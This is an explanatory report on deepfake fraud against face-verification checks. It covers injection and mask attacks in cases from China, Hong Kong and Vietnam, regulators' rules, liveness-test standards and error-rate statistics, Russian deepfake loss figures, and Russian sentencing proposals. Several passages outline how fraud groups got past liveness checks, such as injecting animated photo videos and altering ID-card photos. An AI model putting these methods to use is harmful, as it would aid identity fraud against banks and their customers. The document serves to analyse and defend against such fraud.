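ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask shown to the camera. According to ISO (2023), it covers only attacks at the capture device, which for a face check is the camera.

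Local government employees in the Chinese city of Wenzhou reportedly fooled a facial recognition attendance system by using printed paper masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), which describes the case, is an AI-written summary of press reports.

In a video injection attack, the attacker compromises a device's security to feed in images and videos directly, in place of the genuine camera source, according to *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025) from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. The video may be a deepfake or an old recording of the real person.

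A defence against one kind of attack may miss the other because the two leave different traces. A system that checks for masks may examine skin texture, reflected light, face shape and natural movement, and a plastic mask can fail on all of these. But an injected recording of the real customer shows real skin in real light, and an injected deepfake has no paper edge or screen glare to detect.

An app might check that the picture came straight from the phone's own camera. This would stop an injected video, but someone wearing a mask in front of the camera would still pass this check.

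### A Chinese tax platform

In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described a fraud against the platform that China's State Taxation Administration uses for invoices, which the authorities rely on to track payments and limit tax evasion. A criminal group deceived the platform's identity check and issued false invoices worth US$76.2 million, according to *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a South China Morning Post report based on a Chinese state newspaper.

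The suspects turned high-resolution photographs into videos of people nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. They then fed the videos into the system, bypassing the camera, according to Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids* (2021), a news summary on a security company's website that cites the state news agency Xinhua. This was an injection attack. The movements were presumably the ones the check required, and a check that always requires the same few movements gives little protection against videos prepared in advance.

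The 500 million yuan was the value written on the invoices, and the tax lost would have been much less. *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, wrongly treats the sum as the suspects' takings.

Yuan (2021) reported that prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district described what is almost certainly the same fraud, and that those involved faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information. They had bought the photographs and identity details, and used the same method to help others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. It isn't clear what the tax authority changed afterwards.

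### Loans and bank accounts in Hong Kong

On 25 August 2023, Hong Kong police announced six arrests in their first case of this kind. The group had used face-swapping software to apply for loans in the names of people who had lost their identity cards, RTHK (2023) reported. Between September 2022 and July 2023 it submitted up to 90 applications to 20 banks and other lenders, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders approved four loans, worth HK$200,000 in total.

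That is a success rate of about 4% for all the applications. SCMP reported that at least 20 of them used face swaps. If all four loans came from those, at most one face-swap application in five led to a loan. The group also opened 54 bank accounts with the stolen cards, which could have been more useful to it than the loans.

A different method worked much better in a case police announced in April 2025. Eight suspects allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to apply for bank accounts 44 times, and 30 of the applications succeeded. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, the group first merged a scammer's features with the cardholder's on the picture of the card, then uploaded the scammer's own selfie.

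In this case the false picture was on the card and the face in front of the camera was real, so a liveness check could work perfectly and still let the scammer in. The fraud doesn't fit the definition of a presentation attack or an injection attack very well, because it corrupts the record that the system compares the face with.

Half of the 30 successful applications used a merged face, but the other half replaced the cardholder's photo with the scammer's, which did not require AI. In Ma's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*, Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, said that banks cannot verify everyone's face because they do not hold identity data on all residents. Experts urged banks to check new customers through a government platform instead.

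In a larger case from October 2025, police arrested 22 people, most of them holders of accounts that received the money. They alleged that the group had used the same method, combining its members' features with the photos on lost identity cards, to open accounts and take out loans and credit cards. Police also alleged that more than HK$190 million had passed through 18 accounts, according to SCMP's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. That total includes laundered money, so it does not measure the banks' loss.

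Russia's system compares customers with a record made at enrolment, so it should be less vulnerable to an altered card, though a false enrolment would have the same effect.

### What the regulator in Hong Kong changed

In August 2025 the HKMA added "deepfake detection" to the security measures it expects of banks. Under its list of good practices, apps should take pictures directly from the device's camera, and the liveness test should use a varied, random set of actions. The regulator also encourages banks to compare faces and backgrounds across applications, which could have helped in the April case. Eight people made 44 applications, so some faces must have appeared repeatedly, although perhaps at different banks.

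Banks that had adopted such measures caught over 95% more attacks that used sophisticated, real-time deepfakes, according to HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025). This is official evidence that criminals use live deepfakes against banks' identity checks, as Russia's Interior Ministry warned in more general terms. It is poor evidence of how well the defences work, because a bank that went from catching 20 attacks to 40 would fit this description whether it had faced 50 or 5,000.

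HKMA returned to the subject in September 2026. Its *Remote on-boarding of individual customers* (2026) requires banks to review their systems for accepting new customers online and to keep updating them as criminals' tactics change. Banks must establish that the identity document is genuine and that it belongs to the customer. If they verify the document well, the altered cards of 2025 should no longer work.

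### Hired account holders in Vietnam

In May 2025 police in Vietnam's Thai Binh province described a money-laundering group that had used AI to pass banks' face checks. The group served an illegal gambling website and hired people to open bank accounts. Vietnamese banks require a face scan for transfers of 10 million dong (about US$390) or more. The suspects used AI-generated videos of the account holders' faces, so the holders did not have to be present, according to Viet Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* (2025).

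Police estimated that the group laundered more than one trillion dong, about US$39 million, between September 2024 and April 2025. The money came from gambling, not from bank customers' stolen savings. Moving a trillion dong in amounts of 10 million would take 100,000 transfers. Getting the account holder to pass a face check each time would have been a serious obstacle, which the fake videos seem to have removed.

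Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*, citing police in Ninh Binh province, gives a somewhat different account. It reports 14 arrests and 1,000 frozen accounts, while the Thai Binh report gives 21 people charged and over 500 accounts. The two may describe different stages of one investigation or two linked groups. In the Ninh Binh version, each hired account holder had supplied a 30-second video of their own face, which the ringleader used to make the fakes.

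Neither account makes clear how the videos reached the banks' software. The organiser operated the bank accounts by computer from Taiwan, so injection is more likely than somebody holding a screen up to a phone, though this is an inference.

Vietnam tightened its rules on 31 December 2025, and the central bank gave deepfakes as one of its reasons in a press release, *Về việc ban hành Thông tư sửa đổi, bổ sung* (State Bank of Vietnam, 2025). Since 1 March 2026, *Circular No. 77/2025/TT-NHNN* (State Bank of Vietnam, 2025) has required mobile banking apps to close or suspend themselves when they detect signs of tampering with the app or the phone. Banks must also have their liveness checks certified by a recognised laboratory. Together, the two requirements address injection and presentation attacks.

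It is too early to say how well this works. A second case, involving more than 1,000 bank accounts and software that manipulated phone cameras, became public in June 2026, but the crimes may have come before the new rules. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026), another AI-written summary, doesn't give their date.

| Case | What was false | Result | Who described it |
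|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2021 | Video fed in past the camera | Invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan | Prosecutors |
| Hong Kong, 2023 | Face of the loan applicant | Four loans, HK$200,000 | Police |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | Photo on the identity card | 30 accounts, over HK$1 million laundered | Police |
| Hong Kong, October 2025 | Photo on the identity card | Over HK$190 million moved | Police |
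| Vietnam, 2025 | Video of the account holder | Over 1 trillion dong laundered | Police |

Each of these cases has at least one source other than security vendors, which have products to sell. But most of the details come from police statements made around the time of arrest, and a court may later reach different conclusions.

### T-Bank's search for masks

In late November 2026, less than two weeks after the Interior Ministry's warning, Antipov (2026) reported in *«Т-Банк» хочет научить ИИ отличать лицо клиента от его копии с 3D-принтера* that T-Bank was looking for data to train and test its own liveness model. The bank asked suppliers on the trading platform Roseltorg what such data would cost. It wanted recordings that correspond to Levels 1 and 2 of the tests run by iBeta, an American laboratory, including some with 3D-printed masks. The bank has not confirmed that it will buy anything.

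Such collections are an established product. One supplier, Unidata, offers 53,870 videos that include attacks with silicone masks, according to *Unidata expands demographic diversity in biometric liveness dataset* (Jadhav, 2026). Nothing indicates that T-Bank has approached Unidata.

T-Bank already asks for a selfie when a transaction looks suspicious, such as a customer's first large transfer or a transfer to an unfamiliar number. If the automatic check fails, the customer can answer a security question or speak to an employee by video. The video call is a sensible alternative for customers the software wrongly rejects, but an employee may have trouble recognising a good live face swap.

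Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had fooled T-Bank's current systems with a mask, and the search may simply be early preparation. Masks also seem an expensive way to commit fraud on a large scale, because a criminal needs a new one for each victim. Injected deepfakes don't require a physical object, and the iBeta levels in T-Bank's request do not cover them.

If the same masks appear in both the training and testing parts of the bought data, the model may get an excellent score by recognising masks it has already seen. The bank would learn more by keeping some types of mask out of the training data. Outsiders can't tell whether it plans to do this, because the documents are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

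### The levels and the standard behind them

The levels differ in how much effort goes into the fake. At Level 1, iBeta's testers use fairly simple fakes, such as photographs and images on screens. Level 2 adds three-dimensional masks and specialised equipment. In June 2025 the laboratory introduced Level 3, which simulates well-prepared attackers with hyperrealistic masks.

Sources disagree about where the levels come from. iBeta's leaflet *PAD Testing* (2022) says the ISO standard for presentation attack detection (PAD) established two main levels. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide, says the levels belong to iBeta's programme and calls attributing them to ISO the industry's most repeated mistake. The vendor is probably right, because ISO's summary of the standard lists methods for measuring performance, rules for reporting results and a classification of known attacks, but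 no levels to pass.

Vietnam's circular requires banks to meet "ISO 30107 Level 2 or an equivalent level", so a bank there may have to work out which laboratory's Level 2 counts. T-Bank's request is looser still, since it asks only for data that imitate a Level 2 test. To get a Level 2 result, the bank would have to have iBeta itself attack a finished version of its software.

### Two error rates

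A liveness check can accept a fake or reject a living person. The standard measures the two errors separately:

attack error rate = fakes of one type accepted as live / all fakes of that type shown

genuine-user error rate = live people rejected as fakes / all attempts by live people

Test reports call them the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Lowering one usually raises the other, so one figure is of little use without the other. For example, if T-Bank's model wrongly rejected 1% of genuine selfies, it would send about 1,000 honest customers to the security question or the video call in every 100,000 checks.

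The attack error rate applies to one type of fake at a time, and an average across types can hide a serious weakness. An online guide, *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, gives the example of a system that blocks every printed photo but misses half of the videos replayed on a screen. In a test of 900 photos and 100 replays, the average error rate would be only 5%, but a criminal who knew about the weakness would use a screen and succeed half the time.

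A third measure, IAPMR, is the share of attacks that end in a match when a laboratory tests the whole system, including face recognition. It better reflects the risk a bank faces, since a crude mask might pass as a live face but match nobody.

### What a perfect score means

If a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts with one type of fake and none succeeds, the measured attack error rate is zero. The true rate could be higher, because a rare failure might not occur in 300 attempts.

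If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were above 1%, but more than a fifth of the time if it were 0.5%.

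| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1% is low for a single attempt, but a criminal group that tried once on each of 1,000 accounts would get into about ten.

Innovatrics, which sells face recognition, reports that its product detected all 1,500 fakes in iBeta's tests, and describes this as accepting 0% of presentation attacks. This is a good result, but strictly it supports a rate below about 0.2%, and only for the tested fakes taken together. If the laboratory had used ten types of fake with 150 attempts each, the upper bound for any single type would be 2%.

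The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the 300 attempts used six masks, 50 times each. If a given mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has made only six independent observations, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%. Real tests fall between this case and full independence, so a buyer needs to know how many different masks and people the laboratory used, as well as the number of attempts.

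### Why new attacks are different

Even a large test measures only the attacks it includes. The 1% bound assumes that future fakes will resemble a random sample of those in the laboratory, but criminals can try different methods until one works and then keep using it. Fake-speech detectors have a similar problem with generators that were not in their training data.

Antipov notes that an iBeta test covers one version of the software, on particular devices, in a fixed set of scenarios. Once a bank updates its app or accepts a new model of phone, it is no longer using exactly the system that the laboratory tested. A Level 2 pass from 2024 also doesn't show whether a product can stop newer attacks, such as the hyperrealistic masks covered by Level 3.

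The tests are still useful because requiring a pass removes clearly unsafe products from the market, such as those that a photograph can fool. They also cover the cheapest attacks, which are the ones most criminals can afford. But a certificate is stronger evidence that a check stops known, fairly cheap fakes than that it will stop fakes developed later.

### Standards for injection attacks

A standard for presentation attacks would not have covered the Chinese tax fraud, even if it required tests with very realistic masks. Standards bodies have only recently begun to address this kind of attack.

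| Document | Attacks covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Presentation | Second edition, January 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection | Published in November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Injection | In development, due in 2027 |

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published the technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* on 26 November 2024. National standards bodies sell it under later dates, so the entries dated 2025 and 2026 in some catalogues are probably not new versions. A technical specification has a lower status than a full European standard.

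A laboratory that follows CEN/TS 18099 tries to inject false data and also checks that the system still accepts legitimate users. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, leaves tests with masks and photographs to the ISO 30107 series. A product therefore needs both kinds of test before a bank can compare its defences against the two attacks. iBeta began offering injection tests, with levels up to 3, in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

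ISO is using the European text as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. It circulated a first working draft for comment in April 2025 (ISO, 2025). The planned scope includes enrolment and later checks, and systems that use one or several biometrics, so the standard could be relevant to a service that records both face and voice.

Standards took longer to cover injection partly because it spans two fields. Biometrics experts know how to judge whether a face looks live, while information security experts know how to protect the route from the camera to the software. Biometric Update reported that ISO set up a joint group to bring the two together. The European specification still does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic protections such as secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips that can store a device's secret keys. A bank that relies on such a chip to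 prove a picture came from a real camera needs a separate assessment of the chip.

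## How many deepfake frauds Russia records

In 2026 a police official put Russia's losses to deepfake fraud at 21 billion roubles, while a bank executive put them at just over 2 billion, although both counted about 4,000 victims in the same five months. Neither the ministry nor the bank seems to have published how it arrived at its numbers.

### The published figures

Filippov, of the ministry's investigative department, gave the police figures in his June speech in St Petersburg. Zvezda reported 4,000 victims, losses of 21 billion roubles and an average of "up to 16 million". Vesti's retelling of the RIA Novosti report gives the same number of victims and total losses but no average. The TASS version in Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives only the number of victims.

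Kuznetsov, of Sberbank, told Vesti in early June that deepfake fraudsters stole about 15–16 million roubles on average. Vedomosti published further figures from him on 1 July, which the radio station Govorit Moskva summarised. In September he told RIA Novosti that deepfakes were still a small share of all cyberfraud, according to Prime.

| Who gave the figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Figure |
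|---|---|---|---|
| Filippov | 24 June | People deceived, January–May | 4,000 |
| Filippov | 24 June | Money lost, January–May | 21 billion roubles |
| Filippov | 24 June | Average loss | Up to 16 million roubles |
| Kuznetsov | 6 June | Average loss | 15–16 million roubles |
| Kuznetsov | 1 July | People deceived, January–May | At least 4,000 |
| Kuznetsov | 1 July | Money lost, January–May | Over 2 billion roubles |
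| Kuznetsov | 3 September | Money lost since January | Over 2 billion roubles |
| Kuznetsov | 3 September | Growth in deepfakes over a year and a half | 26-fold |

Kuznetsov gave the same loss figure in September as in July, "over 2 billion" roubles, although it now covered about eight months. At the earlier pace, losses would have reached about 3.2 billion roubles by September. He was probably repeating the old figure, although it would still be true of the larger total.

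### The averages do not match the totals

Filippov's total of 21 billion roubles, divided among 4,000 victims, gives an average loss of 5.25 million roubles, about a third of the 16 million he reportedly mentioned. With an average loss of 16 million, the total would have been 64 billion.

Kuznetsov's figures are less consistent with each other. Two billion roubles divided among 4,000 people is 500,000 each, but at 15–16 million each, 2 billion would be the total for only about 130 victims.

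| Total losses | Average over 4,000 victims | Number of victims if each lost 15–16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 21 billion roubles | 5.25 million | 1,310–1,400 |
| 2 billion roubles | 0.5 million | 125–133 |

The figures could still be compatible if the average covers only the larger frauds. Kuznetsov said in September that criminals generally use deepfakes in targeted attacks, when they could steal a large sum. If 128 victims of such attacks lost 15.5 million roubles each and the other 3,872 victims lost 10,000 each (the sum the fraudsters in Zeya asked for), the losses would total about 2.02 billion roubles, which fits everything Kuznetsov said.

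The same approach works for 21 billion, but only if about a third of the victims lost very large sums, compared with one in thirty for Kuznetsov's total. Nobody has published how the losses were distributed, so this only shows that the averages do not rule out either total. Filippov may also have meant the top of a range, since "up to 16 million" is an odd way to describe an average.

With so few large cases, a single fraud can greatly change the total. The Arup fraud cost about 2 billion roubles at 2026 exchange rates, roughly Kuznetsov's total for all of Russia.

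### What bank customers reported

The Bank of Russia publishes quarterly totals for transfers that customers did not make willingly, including those that fraudsters tricked them into making. *Antifraud measures* (Bank of Russia, 2026) describes these transfers as fraudulent transactions that clients reported to banks. *Countering fraudulent transfers* (Bank of Russia, 2026) gives the figures for the second quarter, and *Мошенники похитили у россиян 7,2 млрд руб. за квартал* (Kalinina, 2026) gives those for the third.

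| Quarter of 2026 | Fraudulent transactions | Money stolen | Average per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 495,761 | 7.40 billion roubles | 14,900 roubles |
| Second | 458,700 | Just under 7.4 billion | About 16,000 |
| Third | 477,400 | 7.2 billion | About 15,000 |

These losses do not subtract refunds. Banks returned just over 520 million roubles in the third quarter, only 7.2% of the money stolen, according to Kommersant's *Банки вернули жертвам мошенников более 520 млн рублей за III квартал* (2026). The much larger sums in the same reviews, such as 2.2 trillion roubles for that quarter, are the value of thefts that banks say they prevented.

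The first quarter and two-thirds of the second give a rough total for January to May:

7.4 + (2/3 × 7.4) ≈ 12.3 billion roubles

Filippov's figure of 21 billion roubles for deepfakes alone is 1.7 times the total for all fraud that customers reported to banks in those months. It is nearly as much as the roughly 22 billion roubles they reported in the first nine months of the year.

Kuznetsov's 2 billion would be about a sixth of the five-month total. He was referring to the number of frauds when he called deepfakes a small share of cyberfraud, and 4,000 is 0.5% of the around 800,000 fraudulent transactions customers reported in five months. The comparison is rough because one victim may make several transfers, which also partly explains why the average bank transaction is about a thirtieth of the average deepfake loss.

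Bank of Russia data don't show how much of the money was stolen using deepfakes. The bank divides thefts by payment channel, such as cards, accounts and the Faster Payments System, which sends money by phone number. Its separate list of attack types includes social engineering, phishing and malware, but not deepfakes. A fake call from a relative would presumably count as social engineering, along with thousands of attacks that used no AI.

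### Losses outside the bank total

Cash losses are probably the biggest gap in the figures. Bank of Russia's *Review of Authorised Frauds* uses data from payment companies, and describes fraudsters who persuade people to hand over their savings in cash. Someone who withdraws their own money and gives it to a courier has not made a fraudulent transfer, so the total probably excludes the loss. The Moscow pensioner who saw a deepfake of a senior official lost 20.6 million roubles in much this way.

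This gap may be growing. Filippov told the legal news agency RAPSI that criminals now used couriers instead of withdrawing stolen money remotely through "drops", people whose bank accounts receive it. Stricter checks on transfers could therefore reduce the bank total partly by causing criminals to steal cash instead.

Other victims never tell their bank. Since October 2025, large banks have had to let customers report fraud in their apps. The Bank of Russia found that many customers who did so had lost small amounts and had never gone to a bank or the police before. Such reports add many cases to the statistics but little money, so similar losses that still go unreported can't account for a gap of billions.

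A victim may also report a theft to the police but not the bank. According to the Bank of Russia's *Anti-fraud measures* (2024), the police send the regulator data on these thefts too. But the data go into a database for exchanging information about fraudsters, and it is unclear whether the losses are also counted in the quarterly totals.

Some frauds against companies may also be missing from the count. Companies' share of the stolen money rose from 7.8% in the first quarter to 11.3% in the second. Introducing a June interview with Kuznetsov, Kommersant wrote that criminals increasingly use deepfakes against companies, which are afraid to speak publicly about attacks. But a company that avoids publicity may still report the theft to its bank.

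Together, these gaps could be very large. According to a Vesti headline in May, cybercriminals moved out 300 billion roubles of stolen money through cryptocurrency in 2025. Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026) puts total thefts for the same year at 29.3 billion. The larger figure may include crimes that the bank total is not meant to cover, but if it is even roughly right, most of the stolen money is missing from the bank data.

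### Could cash explain the 21 billion?

The bank total therefore does not rule out Filippov's figure, but his figure requires a lot of hidden losses. If a tenth of the bank total for January to May, or 1.2 billion roubles, went to deepfake fraudsters, another 19.8 billion would have to be missing from the bank data. That equals about 960 losses the size of the Moscow pensioner's, or more than six a day for five months.

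This is possible, since prosecutors do not publicise every case, but it is hard to reconcile with Filippov's own remark that the technology was not yet so widespread.

Differences in coverage might also explain why Filippov and Kuznetsov disagree. A bank mostly has records of transfers, while the police also receive reports of cash losses. If so, about nine-tenths of deepfake losses would be in forms that Sberbank did not count. However, Kuznetsov described his total as covering the whole country. The two men also gave the same number of victims and almost the same average, which suggests they used at least some of the same data.

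No transcript of Filippov's speech seems to be public. Two news organisations reported 21 billion, so unless one copied the other, the figure is less likely to be a reporter's mistake. The reports do not explain how the ministry reached it.

Kuznetsov's figure is the safer one to use for now. He gave it at least twice, and it fits the bank data without assuming a large hidden total. But it is one bank's estimate, and it could be too low if many victims paid in cash.

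The ministry's total for all IT crime would help, because it should include cash. Filippov told RAPSI how the police figures for the first five months of 2026 had changed from a year earlier:

| Police measure | Change |
|---|---|
| All IT crimes | −31.2% |
| Remote frauds | −26.5% |
| Thefts | −17.8% |
| Money stolen | −24.1% |

Without the underlying totals, these percentages do not show what share of the losses involved deepfakes. The police and the banks also seem to be measuring different things. The police recorded a sharp fall, but the losses reported by bank customers averaged about 7.3 billion roubles a quarter in 2025 and almost exactly the same in the first three quarters of 2026. The police and bank figures do not cover identical periods.

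### How a fraud gets recorded as a deepfake

The ministry does not seem to have published a rule for deciding which frauds count as deepfake fraud. Filippov wants the law to define a deepfake, so investigators may not yet share a definition. In most cases, the police probably rely on the victim's report that a son's voice or a manager's face turned out to be fake.

Confirming that a fraudster used AI requires a recording. A voice message may still be on the victim's phone, but a video call usually leaves nothing to examine unless somebody recorded it. Without a recording, an investigator can establish that the real manager never made the call, which proves impersonation but not the use of AI.

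When a recording exists, the police can send it to a forensic examiner. Anastasia Gromova, deputy head of the ministry's forensic centre, said in June that the centre makes fakes with the latest software and sends them to every examiner in the country for practice, Govorit Moskva reported. The ministry was also testing AI programs that detect deepfakes, according to Vedomosti. The police were therefore still improving their ability to check recordings when they counted the 4,000 victims. It is unclear how many of those cases an examiner checked.

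The police can undercount or overcount deepfakes. They may miss one because the victim never suspected it, or because the investigator recorded the case as an ordinary phone fraud. They may also record a deepfake where there was none, for example when a stranger in uniform posed as an officer on a video call. Some victims may also find it less embarrassing to say they fell for a perfect fake than to admit they trusted a stranger.

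The count can be too high even if the police miss many real cases. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 remote frauds involve a deepfake. The police recognise 60% of these, but also wrongly apply the label to 2% of the others:

- Real deepfakes recorded: 0.60 × 1,000 = 600
- Other frauds recorded as deepfakes: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980
- Total recorded: 2,580

The police would miss 400 deepfakes but still record more than two and a half times the true number. If they wrongly labelled only 0.1% of the other frauds as deepfakes, they would record about 700, which is too low. Nobody has published either error rate for Russia, so the figure of 4,000 could be too high or too low.

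The average loss in recorded deepfake frauds is probably higher than the average in all deepfake frauds. Victims are more likely to report a loss of 20 million roubles than one of 10,000, and investigators are more likely to look closely at how the larger fraud was carried out.

The number of victims can also differ from the number of crimes. In Zeya, several people sent money after someone hijacked an acquaintance's account. Police could reasonably record that as one fraud or as several victims.

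### How fast the numbers are growing

The 26-fold increase is hard to interpret because the reports differ on what increased. Vedomosti's *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026) applied it to the number of deepfakes, while Govorit Moskva applied it to the amount of deepfake material on the internet. Prime's opening sentence applied it to cases of fraud, but Kuznetsov, quoted below it, mentions only "the number of deepfakes". Deepfakes and fraud cases could grow at very different rates, since a single fake video may deceive nobody or hundreds of people.

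The starting number is also missing. If the increase did apply to victims, and there were 4,000 in five months, there would have been only about 150 in a comparable period at the start of 2025. A large multiple is easier to reach from a small starting number, and some of the growth may come from police and banks looking for deepfakes more often.

Growing 26-fold in 18 months means doubling a little faster than every four months. At that rate, the increase since the start of 2025 would have reached about 37-fold by September, but Kuznetsov still gave it as 26-fold. As with the losses, he had probably not updated the figure.

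VisionLabs, whose products include a deepfake detector, has reported a slower increase. According to Vesti, its chief executive, Dmitry Markov, told the newspaper Izvestia that 84 unique deepfakes had come to light in Russia in 2024 and 627 in 2025, and that the number had reached about 900 by September 2026. "Unique" presumably means that each video is counted once, however often criminals use it.

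The figure of 900 is 10.7 times the earlier 84, but the trend since 2025 depends on whether the 900 is a running total that includes earlier years or counts only the deepfakes found in 2026.

| Meaning of "about 900" | New deepfakes per month, 2025 | New deepfakes per month, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 45 | 34 |
| 2026 only | 52 | 113 |

The pace more than doubled on one reading and fell by a quarter on the other. Vesti's phrasing allows both, although separate yearly counts seem a little more natural.

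Markov added that criminals reuse each deepfake, producing tens of thousands of attacks a year. Even 20,000 attacks would mean using each of the 900 deepfakes about 22 times. Such reuse suits a fake celebrity or official, whom many people would recognise, better than a fake son, who is useful only against his own family. VisionLabs may therefore be counting mostly fakes aimed at many people and missing private ones like the voice messages in Zeya. Izvestia was writing about false information as well as fraud, so some of the 900 may not have been used to steal money.

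Both companies benefit when people worry about deepfakes. VisionLabs can sell more detection software, and may find more fakes because more customers use it. Vesti reports that Kuznetsov has promoted Sberbank's own detector, Aletheia, which he says can recognise deepfakes on mobile devices. But Sberbank's loss figure is a tenth of the ministry's, so the bank is not obviously exaggerating the threat. A bank also has a reason to report low losses, since customers may blame it for failing to stop the transfers.

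### Services and prices

Zvezda and Rossiyskaya Gazeta attributed Filippov's figure of more than 150,000 deepfake services to unnamed experts. Vesti's version of the RIA Novosti report did not mention the experts and presented the number as his own. None of the three explains what counts as a service. The figure might include apps that put a friend's face into a film scene, and it might separately count dozens of websites that resell access to the same program.

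Even if the number of services is right, it is a poor measure of crime. There would be more than 37 services for every recorded victim, so most of them probably have little to do with fraud, and one good service is enough for a large criminal group.

In November CNews, citing Izvestia, reported that deepfakes had become more than 100 times cheaper to make in two years. The estimate came from Marina Pavlova, the founder of a legal-aid agency. Grigory Osipov, an independent specialist in cryptocurrency investigations, said that a good fake used to cost more than $500, depending on its complexity, and that a single deepfake now costs $5 or less. Neither seems to have published price data over time. The two prices may also be for different products, since $500 was for a high-quality fake and $5 may buy a simpler one.

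Kuznetsov gave an even lower cost of about 50 roubles (about 60 US cents). CNews gave the same figure as the price of renting a deepfake rather than buying one, so the exact decline is uncertain. Prices have almost certainly fallen a lot, though, because anyone can now make a basic fake with an ordinary app.

The price of the fake hardly matters in the largest frauds. At the November exchange rate, $500 is about 41,000 roubles, a tiny fraction of the average take of 15–16 million. These frauds also need people to research the victim, keep up the deception for weeks and collect the cash, and a cheaper video doesn't reduce those costs much.

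The price makes much more difference to a fraud like the one in Zeya. A 41,000-rouble fake would lose money unless at least five friends sent 10,000 roubles each, but a single transfer would cover the cost of a 50-rouble one. Cheaper deepfakes should therefore lead mainly to more small frauds, which victims are less likely to report.

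## Russian law and the ministry's proposals

Using a deepfake to steal money is already a crime in Russia, but the law treats the fake like any other deception. Officials and politicians tried several times in 2026 to change that, but as of early December none of their proposals seems to have become law. The anti-fraud measures that did pass mostly cover payments, phone numbers and loans, so they apply whether or not the fraudster used AI.

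### Fraud, theft and their penalties

Article 159 of the Criminal Code defines fraud as taking someone's property, or the right to it, by deception or abuse of trust. This covers any kind of deception, so someone who takes money by posing as the victim's son commits the same offence whether he uses a cloned voice, an impression or a text message.

The maximum sentence depends mainly on the size of the loss and on whether the fraudsters worked as a group.

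| Type of fraud | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Basic offence | 2 years |
| By a group that planned it together, or with significant harm to the victim | 5 years |
| Large sum | 6 years |
| By an organised group, or an especially large sum | 10 years |

The threshold for an especially large sum has long been 1 million roubles. The Moscow pensioner who saw a fake official lost about 20 times that, so the people who deceived him already face the highest maximum sentence. Someone working alone who got 10,000 roubles with a cloned voice, as in Zeya, might face only two years.

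Under Supreme Court guidance from 2017, a criminal who empties an account using a code the victim read out has usually committed theft under Article 158. This is because the victim never agreed to hand over the money. Theft carries up to ten years in prison in the most serious cases. A deepfake that passes an automated face check is harder to classify because it may not deceive any person. Prosecutors would probably choose between theft, fraud against the lender and a separate article on computer fraud.

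### Should a deepfake add to the sentence?

In July 2026 deputies from the nationalist party LDPR and two senators introduced a bill to make deepfakes an aggravating circumstance, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The bill covers AI-made recordings and images of invented people, or of real people saying or doing things they never said or did. The sponsors argue that realistic fakes make fraud, slander and other crimes easier to commit, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

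The Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, drafted a much broader rule the same month. It would apply to any crime committed with information and communication technologies, including AI, according to BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026). Anton Tkachev, a senior member of the information policy committee in the Duma (the lower house of parliament), supported the idea because fraudsters use AI, Zvezda reported. Another deputy, Alexander Tolmachev, told Life.ru that the punishment would not be for using AI in itself. In June, the Justice Ministry had proposed a heavier penalty for deepfake deception than for ordinary deception, according to Antipov.

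The committee's wording would cover almost every remote fraud. The Interior Ministry linked 690,000 crimes in 2025 to internet fraud, according to Ferenets, and presumably nearly all of them used a phone or a computer. A court would then have the same reason to increase the sentence for fraud by plain text message as for fraud with a cloned voice. The rule would in effect increase sentences for remote fraud generally, and it has little to do with deepfakes.

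The LDPR bill is narrower, but the government and the Supreme Court had reservations. The government said that other branches of law do not yet regulate deepfakes, so courts might apply the new term incorrectly. The Supreme Court pointed out that few criminal cases involve AI, and preferred adding the use of a deepfake to particular offences, such as fraud.

An aggravating circumstance can lead to a longer sentence only within the existing maximum, while adding deepfakes to the fraud article could move the crime into a higher sentencing bracket. If lawmakers changed the article, the lone fraudster with the cloned voice would face up to five years instead of two.

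An aggravating circumstance also has a less obvious effect. Under Russian sentencing rules, a defendant who cooperates with investigators or repays the victim can normally get no more than two-thirds of the maximum term, but only if there are no aggravating circumstances. For the most serious frauds the cap is:

2/3 × 10 years = 6 years and 8 months

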